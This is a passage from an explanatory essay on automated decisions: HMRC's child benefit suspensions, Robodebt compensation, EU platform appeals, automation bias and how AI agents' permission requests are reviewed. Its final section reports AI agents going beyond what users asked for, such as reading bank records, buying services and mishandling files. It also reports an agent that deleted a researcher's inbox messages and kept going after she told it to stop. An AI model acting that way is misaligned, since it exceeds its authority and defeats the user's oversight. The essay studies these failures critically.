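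HMRC knew that the data could not establish where somebody lived. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked whether each claimant was still on a British payroll, and took no action against those who were. The staff it wanted for the full rollout were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Operational, analytical and policy staff had agreed to this at a workshop, without a formal assessment of the risk. The period covered by the data also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

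By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot's, as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
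| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

About 59% of the suspended claimants in the rollout were eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* had earlier put the share at 63%. The true share may be lower than either figure, because HMRC responded to the outcry by letting people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they qualified, and some who had emigrated may have been wrongly cleared.

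Still, HMRC could have spared thousands of these families by training the new staff in August to do a simpler version of the payroll check. It trained them only once the problems became public, and they finished the check for all open cases by mid-November. The pilot should also have been a warning, because 1,411 of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC considered this a good result and a reason to keep suspending payments first.

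HMRC says that its staff decided on each suspension and that it did not use automated decision-making. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the system AI, but that label is doubtful because comparing two lists doesn't require AI. HMRC's account may be literally true, but the workers who handled the enquiries had little besides the travel match to judge by. HMRC had considered them too inexperienced to read payroll records, and it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October alone.

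### Asking and accusing

All three agencies replaced a fact that was hard to establish with one they could look up. They used an annual total in place of fortnightly earnings, and treated an unanswered questionnaire as dishonesty and an outbound flight as emigration. Bank of America's three fraud indicators worked the same way. Each was a fair reason to investigate someone, but the agencies used it to shift the burden of proof onto that person.

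Asking claimants for evidence has some merit, because they know when they worked or came home, and an agency that pays people on trust has to check sometimes. HMRC reasoned that writing to a small group was less trouble for the public than making every family reconfirm its claim. This is a good argument for sending a letter, but not for stopping payments the same day. HMRC had described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden". Claimants who had travelled to most European countries then received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

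Collecting before review also shifts the burden of delay onto the claimant. An agency still trying to recover money has a reason to settle the case quickly, but once it has stopped a payment or seized a refund, the claimant goes without the money until the case is settled. HMRC could not tell auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. It tracked complaints about all its child benefit checks and saw no rise, but it had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Telephone calls did give an indication, rising from 4% of open cases in mid-September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC opened more than half of all its enquiries after that.

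Since March 2026, HMRC has instead checked payroll records first and given families a month to reply before suspending anything. It also uses ferry and rail data, and it began with only 50 new cases a week. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery.

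### After the refund

Australia refunded the money it had collected through averaging and cancelled the remaining debts. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million, which is less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. The inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known. Lawyers used them to argue that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026, and legal and administrative costs could bring its total to A$548.5 million.

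The settlement compensates victims for harms that a refund does not cover. They can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on whether the government took money they did not owe, or ask for an individual assessment, which covers further financial losses and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Unlike the first settlement, it also covers people who became psychiatrically ill after someone close to them died, if the debt had materially contributed to the death. Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected with the debts, and that no amount of money could be adequate.

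People had to act even to receive compensation. About 125,000 claimants had registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), under a third of the number who received unlawful debts. Anyone who wants more than the fixed payment has to submit evidence of harm. One objector told the court that people in severe financial hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records at the time. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

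The British suspensions did less damage, because most were short. HMRC had resolved 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, and it paid the missing benefits. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. HMRC regards the low total as a sign that claimants fared reasonably well. The total may also be low because few people applied. Applicants had to show financial loss or distress, and someone who had borrowed money for a month's groceries may not have thought it worth filling in another form.

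Michigan's victims faced much larger demands, and some filed for bankruptcy before the state admitted its mistake. Claims in Australia are still growing. In October 2026, the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for a different set of unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

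### Simple rules and AI

These systems mostly used simple rules, not machine learning. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and HMRC's was a comparison of two databases. Their error rates are therefore not evidence of how often a modern AI system would misjudge a claimant. An AI system that read payslips might be far more accurate than averaging, because the payslips would show that the woman in the example started work in the fourteenth fortnight.

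No system could have worked out what she earned each fortnight from her annual total alone, because the total doesn't show when she earned the money. A sophisticated model could estimate the likely pattern, and might be right more often than dividing by 26, but its estimate would still be a guess, and the law required the government to use her actual earnings. An agency that treats a failure to respond as proof of a debt, and collects before anyone has looked at the evidence, will harm people even if its model is good, though fewer of them.

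AI could make mistakes in automated decisions harder to find. Robodebt's income averaging was easy to understand, so a tribunal member could explain exactly what was wrong with it in a few pages. If a model combines hundreds of patterns into a fraud score, neither the claimant nor the tribunal may be able to find the mistake. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and explain in plain language how automated decisions work. These measures would have exposed Robodebt quickly, but they would reveal less about a model whose code doesn't show why it scored one person higher than another.

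US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that the government classes as high-impact. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and go through a new legal procedure if an update effectively changes the rule the system applies. This might have caught HMRC's accidental move from one year of travel data to five. But the requirement would have to cover more than software, because HMRC's most damaging change was to let temporary staff stop payments before anyone had checked the payroll.

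## What appeals correct and what they miss

When Australians won appeals against Robodebt, the department changed their debts but kept using the same method on everyone else. Appeals address only the mistakes that people contest, so their effect depends on who appeals and what happens after an appeal succeeds. The European Union is a good place to study this because its Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to appeal and requires the platforms to publish the results.

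### The European procedure

When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must be clear and specific and must cite the law or term of service the user supposedly broke, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The platform must also disclose whether it used automation to reach the decision.

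Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint, but it may not rely on automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies. All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Lawmakers left the decisions non-binding because they feared creating a private court system. Users can still sue, but few will do so over a deleted post.

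In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed almost 50 million of them (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

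Platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 show a higher reversal rate. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 45.3 million internal complaints with a published outcome. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. Users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints.

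Most of the largest platforms published another round of reports in August 2026. Apple reversed its decision in 8 of 370 account appeals, or about 2% (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*).

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate". But the reversal rate can differ greatly from the error rate.

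Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 10%. If users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones, the platform receives 40 appeals from the first group and 45 from the second. A perfect reviewer would overturn 40 of these 85 removals, or 47%. This reversal rate is almost five times the error rate, and 60 wrongly removed posts stay down because their owners never appealed.

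The table compares this with two variations. In the first, the platform makes appealing so easy that 80% of wrongly penalised users and 40% of rightly penalised users appeal. In the second, as many people appeal as before, but the reviewer repeats half of the original mistakes.

| | Original example | Easier appeals | Weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from wrongly penalised users | 40 | 80 | 40 |
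| Appeals from rightly penalised users | 45 | 360 | 45 |
| Decisions overturned | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 47% | 18% | 24% |
| Wrong removals left standing | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The platform's error rate is 10% in all three columns. Making appeals easier cuts the reversal rate by more than half, even though the platform corrects twice as many mistakes. A weaker reviewer also lowers the reversal rate, but leaves more mistakes uncorrected. Someone who sees only the reversal rate can't tell whether appeals became easier or the reviewer became weaker.

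YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate could therefore mean that it moderates carefully, that it attracts many hopeless appeals, or that its reviewers seldom change a decision. Apple's 2% is equally ambiguous. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, over 90% of all such suspensions that Maynard counted. It may well receive many hopeless appeals, or it may just be quick to judge appeals unfounded.

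A high reversal rate doesn't always mean that the original decisions were wrong. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), points out that some users fix the problem before they appeal, and that platforms generally judge an appeal under their current rules even if the rules have changed since the penalty. SHEIN's rate might be so high because sellers correct their listings or supply missing paperwork.

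To measure its error rate, a platform has to recheck a random sample of all its removals, including those that nobody appealed. The Act requires platforms to report the error rates of their automated moderation, but each platform measures its own. An outside auditor could check the figure by rechecking a few thousand randomly chosen removals.

### Winning by default

Outside appeals bodies have struggled most with suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, began accepting these cases in June 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had received more than 14,000, of which over 5,000 were eligible for review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). To judge a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It received the material and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases, under 3% of those eligible.

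Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Some platforms told the centre they couldn't find the post. Others sent the short biography from the user's profile, which was of little use.

If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 default decisions in the year to March, mostly about accounts, out of roughly 10,300 decisions in total. But a default decision does not restore the account, because the platform is free to ignore it. The centre hears every week from users who feel let down.

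Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, said platforms often blame "operational limitations". This is hard to accept as a general excuse. A company that bans someone over a post ought to know which post it was. If it acted on a pattern of behaviour, there may be no single post to send, but it should still have the activity records that triggered the ban.

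Default decisions also make the statistics misleading. If defaults count as losses, platforms lost 88% of the centre's decisions, compared with 59% where the centre saw the content. Most of those cases were complaints about posts a platform had left up. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it could examine and 35% of the account suspensions. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5% of all disputes decided by outside bodies in the second half of 2025, which probably also includes many defaults.

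Even the 35% may be unrepresentative. Platforms chose which evidence to hand over, and may have found this easiest when the violation was obvious. In one such case, the centre upheld TikTok's ban of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment. The thousands of suspensions it couldn't examine may contain a higher share of mistakes.

More people now use Appeals Centre Europe. It received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could properly review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That rate rose from 59%, but the mix of cases also changed, with many more disputes about scams, so the increase doesn't show that moderation got worse. The centre noticed some improvement in what Meta shares about suspended accounts. Google sent two of the more than 850 items the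 centre requested.

The centre does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material, impersonation or hacked accounts, so it cannot review some of the most serious accusations. A European whom Meta accused of child exploitation, as it did a Californian gym owner, could not have used it, and neither could someone banned for what a hacker posted. There is probably a good reason for the first exclusion, since possessing such images is a crime. But some child-protection hotlines may lawfully examine them, so an independent check on these bans should be possible.

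Sullivan and colleagues, who write from an industry partnership that brings the platforms together on this subject, are more worried about fees. They describe a laboratory experiment from 2018 and 2019 that influenced the Act, in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec modeled content moderation as a game. Adding an outside dispute process made the provider's decisions more accurate. But complainants in the game paid a noticeable fee, which was refunded only if they won, and the outside decision was binding. The final Act allows only a small fee, and the dispute bodies have dropped even that because users can choose a free competitor. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality.

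The experiment doesn't show how a system with different rules would work. A fee might also discourage weak complaints, and a body that earns money from each case has some reason to want more of them. But charging users would not have produced the missing evidence in thousands of account disputes. The experiment's other condition, that platforms must obey default decisions, would have helped more because it gives them a strong reason to avoid such decisions.

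The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers carried out, lists five problem areas: fees, disagreements over eligibility, the exchange of information, how platforms tell users about the dispute bodies, and whether platforms carry out the decisions. There is little data on whether they do. The centre decided over 1,000 disputes that three civil society groups had brought about posts left online, and it knew of only a handful in which the platform had followed its recommendation.

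### What a working appeal needs

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people will accept AI systems' authority only if they can get an impartial second look, with published timelines and "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". The European cases suggest what this requires in practice.

People who have lost their accounts must still be able to appeal. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, found in May 2026 that Meta had suspended the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment rental service, apparently because they were linked to a Facebook account it had already disabled. He told Ströbele Romero (*Metas Willkür unterworfen*, 2026) that he followed the link to object and saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any.

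Users who appeal also need to know which rule they are accused of breaking. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta often tells people they broke a guideline without saying which one, although Meta maintains that it gives the reasons the Act requires. The Commission's preliminary findings were that Facebook and Instagram users also could not explain their side or supply evidence. The Brussels Times reports in *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) that Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. On 30 November the Commission made the promise legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry it out.

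This is a useful change, particularly for someone who can show that a hacker controlled the account. But it doesn't specify who will read the files or how much of the reading will be automated. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, wants the Commission to press Meta to set clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans, according to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026).

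Platforms must keep evidence for as long as an appeal is possible. According to Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025), a user has six months to complain, and an outside body normally has up to 90 days to decide. A platform should therefore keep the disputed post and the rest of the account for at least nine months, and longer if a case is still open. If it deletes them sooner, the user can win the appeal and have nothing to recover. Storing the data creates a privacy risk, which the platform can reduce by giving only reviewers access and letting the owner ask for early deletion.

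Appeals also need a reviewer who isn't bound to repeat the original decision. TSPA explains that platforms commonly use the same tools and structures for the original decision and the appeal, and sometimes give the second reviewer little or no extra information. They do this because if the two stages apply different standards, software may ban a user again as soon as a reviewer has restored the account. The Next Web reports a similar case in which Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later for copyright, and then reinstated it. A better way to keep the stages consistent is to make the result of the appeal binding on the software, so that the reviewer can disagree with the first decision without starting a cycle of bans.

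Deadlines matter because losses continue during the wait. The Appeals Centre's turnaround averaged 65 days in the year to March and has since fallen by about two weeks. When Meta took down the Instagram page of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, festivals that worked with the platform began to doubt its stability, and some stopped replying. The appeal failed, and after a few months Meta disabled the page permanently.

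A deadline achieves little unless the platform faces a consequence for missing it. The simplest would be to restore every account automatically, but that would also bring back people the platform was right to ban. In the few suspensions that the Appeals Centre could examine, the platform was right about two-thirds of the time. A milder consequence would be to let users see and download their data until the platform produces its evidence, except where the material may be illegal. This would put some pressure on the platform and spare innocent users the worst loss.

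### From one reversal to the rule

In the original example, 60 wrong removals remain even if every appeal is decided correctly. The platform can find many of them by examining why other appeals succeeded. Suppose 30 of the 40 successful appeals concern medical photographs that a classifier mistook for pornography. If 40% of the people affected appealed, the classifier made about 75 such mistakes, and 45 of those photographs are still missing. The platform can correct the classifier, run it again on the medical pictures it removed, and restore those 45 without waiting for more appeals, which would leave 15 wrong removals.

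TSPA notes that platforms rarely recheck old penalties after changing a policy, because there are too many. That objection was stronger when people had to do all the checking, but software can now sort through old removals with little human effort. Discord says it restored every account affected by its faulty picture matching, whether or not the owner had appealed.

Outside bodies can give limited help in spotting such patterns. The Appeals Centre decides individual disputes and doesn't comment on a platform's policies in its decisions. But it has given the Commission examples of recurring problems, such as Slovak hate speech that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. In disputes brought by the Slovak group digiQ, the Centre overturned 84% of the decisions it could review.

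Appeals are weakest when the rule itself is bad. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms of service, and 1% removed material reported as illegal. The Appeals Centre considers human rights when it interprets those terms, but it mainly checks whether the platform followed its own policy. If a platform correctly applies an unfair rule, most appeals will fail, and the low reversal rate will make its moderation look good.

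### When AI decides the appeal

There is a reasonable case for letting AI decide appeals. A language model can answer in seconds, while an outside body may take two months, so a shop that lost its page on Friday could have it back for the weekend. A model can also read many languages, which makes it more practical to let users explain their appeals in their own words. TSPA warns that these free-form explanations make appeals much more complicated to process, and a model removes a good part of that burden. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so the outcome can depend on who reviews the appeal.

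Cost is a weaker argument against human review than it first appears. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's total, the work would take about 3.8 million hours, or roughly 4,000 full-time staff for half a year. That workforce is large, but it would be spread over companies that include several of the richest in the world. Account bans would need more than five minutes each, but they are only part of the total.

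The main danger is that the AI reviewing appeals makes the same mistakes as the system that made the first decision. Suppose a model is right about 950 of the same 1,000 removals, an accuracy of 95%. If all 50 of its mistakes are among the 100 posts that the platform wrongly removed, it will still reject half of the deserving appeals. This is the weaker reviewer in the table. A second model from the same company, trained on similar examples and given the same picture and caption, could easily behave like this. Its consistency then does harm, because everyone with the same kind of post loses, however often they appeal.

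Human reviewers can repeat the software's errors too, especially if they follow the same unclear guidelines or see its verdict first, so human and automated reviewers should face the same test. A platform can collect past cases in which it eventually admitted a mistake, hide the outcomes, and count how many the reviewer would have corrected. Meta's claim that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human staff doesn't show how well it would do on this test, because the figure covers all moderation decisions, not just the difficult ones that people appeal.

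TSPA describes a cautious practice in which platforms mostly use automation to rank appeals, decide those with the lowest impact and reject appeals from users who have abused the system. Meta has gone much further. The Next Web reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight of an appeal and how an appeal can work if the same automated system judges it.

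One compromise is to let AI grant an appeal against an account ban but not reject one. If the model wrongly restores an account, the platform can ban it again, whereas a wrong final rejection may lead to the account's deletion. Most innocent users would get a fast answer, and people would review only the appeals the model did not grant. Fraudsters would soon learn which explanations get accounts restored, so the platform would have to limit automatic restoration, perhaps to established accounts whose owners have confirmed their identity.

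European law allows such an arrangement, but it may also allow much less. Article 20 requires supervision by qualified staff without specifying how closely they must look. Having an employee read every rejection clearly meets the requirement, but a company could argue that checking one in a thousand does too.

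## When a human reviewer changes the outcome

Having an employee read every rejection helps only if the employee sometimes correctly disagrees with the software. Staff took part in some of Michigan's fraud findings and, according to HMRC, in every child benefit suspension, but a large share of both were still wrong.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence he reviews suggests that people mostly can't.

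He also thinks such policies can do harm. An agency would struggle to defend a faulty algorithm that cuts off benefits by itself. It can more easily defend one that only advises an official, even if the official agrees every time. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the official, who didn't design it and may have had no way to check it.

Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. Under this rule, HMRC would have had to show that its temporary workers could catch errors in travel data.

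This is a strong argument against counting a reviewer as a safeguard without testing the review. But it doesn't follow that removing the reviewer would make anyone safer. That depends on how often reviewers catch mistakes and what resources they have.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. Much of the evidence for it comes from medicine, where researchers can often find out the right answer later.

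Wang and colleagues (2023), cited in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans. In this randomised crossover study, each clinician judged every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. With the AI's help, they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 diagnoses. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician got the same scan right without it. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

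The 45.5% is a share of the remaining mistakes, so it doesn't mean clinicians followed bad advice almost half the time. When the AI was wrong about a scan they could diagnose correctly alone, they switched to a wrong answer in about a quarter of cases. The AI also corrected 833 mistakes, and average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Still, the clinicians were unaware that the AI had misled them, and all 20 interviewed afterwards denied it.

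Later experiments found a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Correct verdicts raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. Experience reduces the harm from wrong verdicts but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the very experienced fell from 82% to below 50%.

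*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast imaging cases with wrong AI estimates of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's treatment to follow the AI. A content moderator might likewise recognise a photograph as medical and approve an automated ban anyway.

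These were tests, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Real reviewers may try harder when somebody's income is at stake. But HMRC's temporary workers had nothing comparable to the scan the doctors could examine.

### Fifty seconds per case

Suppose software flags 10,000 cases a day and an organisation has 20 reviewers, each working seven hours. Each reviewer has to close 500 cases a day, which leaves about 50 seconds per case if nobody takes a break.

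Fifty seconds is enough time to look at a picture and its caption, but not to read an account's history, ring a customer or compare payslips with a tax record. If each case took five minutes, the organisation would need 119 reviewers.

Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green described human overseers as often "on a tight schedule". Hurrying reviewers gives them less evidence, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workloads and time pressure also make automation bias more likely.

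An organisation can give reviewers more time per case by sending them fewer cases, provided it sends the right ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. For the 10,000 cases, the 20 reviewers would therefore have 129 seconds per reviewed case with the first system and 170 with the second. The system that needed less review was probably better at identifying its own doubtful cases, which an overall accuracy score doesn't measure.

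### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only a fraud score has no basis for disagreeing with it. The bank clerk who rang the customer on holiday was useful because she could find out something that wasn't in the transaction records. Such independent evidence matters more than the reviewer's intelligence or goodwill.

It also helps if reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. An organisation that did this could count how often its reviewers abandoned a correct judgement. Organisations could also hide the AI's answer when it is more likely to mislead than to help. Wang and colleagues estimated from a simulation that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they didn't test it on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress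 poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar approach.

Hiding the software's answer from reviewers is harder in enforcement, because they know that cases reach the queue when the software suspects something. An organisation could mix in some cases that the software had not flagged. That would take up scarce time but stop reviewers from assuming that everyone they see is guilty. Including cases with a known answer would also reveal which reviewers approve everything.

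Reviewers need the authority to reject the software's decisions, and their rulings have to take effect. Discord's reviewers cleared some accounts, but a bug kept them banned. Reviewers also need a way to stop a bad rule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that assesses job applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the software's evaluation, and others who monitor many applications for problems can switch the evaluation off. Without that second power, a moderator who sees account after account banned over chessboards can only restore them one at a time.

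Disagreeing with an automated penalty must not damage a reviewer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns about throughput metrics, which reward people for the number of cases they close. If approving a penalty takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a reviewer with 500 cases to close will approve most of them. Asking for a short reason for each approval would remove this incentive, but it would slow reviews.

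Finally, the organisation has to decide what happens if no reviewer responds. If a ban takes effect after 24 hours unless a reviewer objects, a staff shortage leads to bans that nobody has reviewed. If the ban lapses instead, some violators go unpunished during a shortage. For severe penalties, letting the penalty lapse is usually the better default, because the organisation can bring the case again and controls how many reviewers it hires. A theft in progress may justify a short freeze before review, but the freeze should also lapse unless a reviewer confirms it.

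### Every case, a sample, or only the penalties

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 flags are wrong. A reviewer with 50 seconds catches 20% of the wrong flags she sees, and one with five minutes catches 80%. Assume for simplicity that neither ever clears a guilty person. The 20 reviewers could spend 50 seconds deciding each case. They could instead spend five minutes on each case in a random sample and let the other penalties go ahead. Or the organisation could adopt a one-sided rule, under which the software may queue a case but only a person may impose the penalty.

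| | Approve every case | Random sample | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed per day | 10,000 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Time per case | 50 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wrong flags caught | 200 | 134 | 134 |
| Innocent people penalised | 800 | 866 | 34 |
| Cases left waiting | 0 | 0 | 8,320 |

Having reviewers approve every case catches only 66 more mistakes than having them check a sample, and it leaves them little time to work out what caused any of the mistakes. The 134 wrong flags found in the sample can point to a faulty rule, as successful appeals can, but sampling doesn't help most of the people who are wrongly penalised in the meantime.

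Human reviewers should also sample cases that the software did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food benefits. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors if the AI found every detectable error, and 17 did if it found 60%. Adding ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised those numbers to 27 and 25, so the result depended less on how many errors the AI found.

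The one-sided rule protects innocent people far better, but its backlog grows by 8,320 cases a day. About 7,500 of those cases involve people who did break the rules. To stop this growth, the organisation would have to hire about 100 more reviewers or reserve the rule for its most severe penalties, such as bans on established accounts.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes a one-sided rule for humanitarian aid. The software ranks households in a queue, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has trained it only on synthetic data so far. The rule is weaker for aid than for bans, because a household that nobody reviews gets no aid. If the money runs out halfway down the queue, the software has in effect rejected the rest by ranking them low. Nowak cites a programme in Togo whose phone-data rankings missed 53% of the eligible households. For aid and benefit applications, a one-sided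 rule needs a deadline for a person to review each case, and reviewers should also take some cases at random from the bottom of the queue.

### Agents that ask for permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or booking travel, often ask their users for permission before they act. This makes the user a reviewer, who may have to approve dozens of requests in an hour.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. A better test is whether people stop the dangerous ones. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that people in Anthropic's tests blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early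 in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier didn't get worse.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it has made the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers may also have cared less than people protecting their own files. Neither point explains why the testers became so much less careful within a session. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

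Some programmers admit to approving AI agents' permission requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, because people tend to describe themselves generously. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

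*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people who don't work in software each supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who reviewed every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. For another 44, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to them, including all seven overreaching ones, and they let through 46% of those seven.

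The remaining 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group did worst, letting through 60% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. All three groups felt highly in control.

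Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a person can decide on the spot that they want the lounge pass, and no real money was at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group separately, which makes the comparison with that group less reliable. But a person who approves the deletion of an old timesheet without having asked for it is a weak safeguard for anything else the agent might delete.

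Many requests also lack information that reviewers need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effects clear (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

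Asking too rarely is dangerous for a different reason. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. If the email program itself had required her approval for every deletion, the agent could not have gone ahead.

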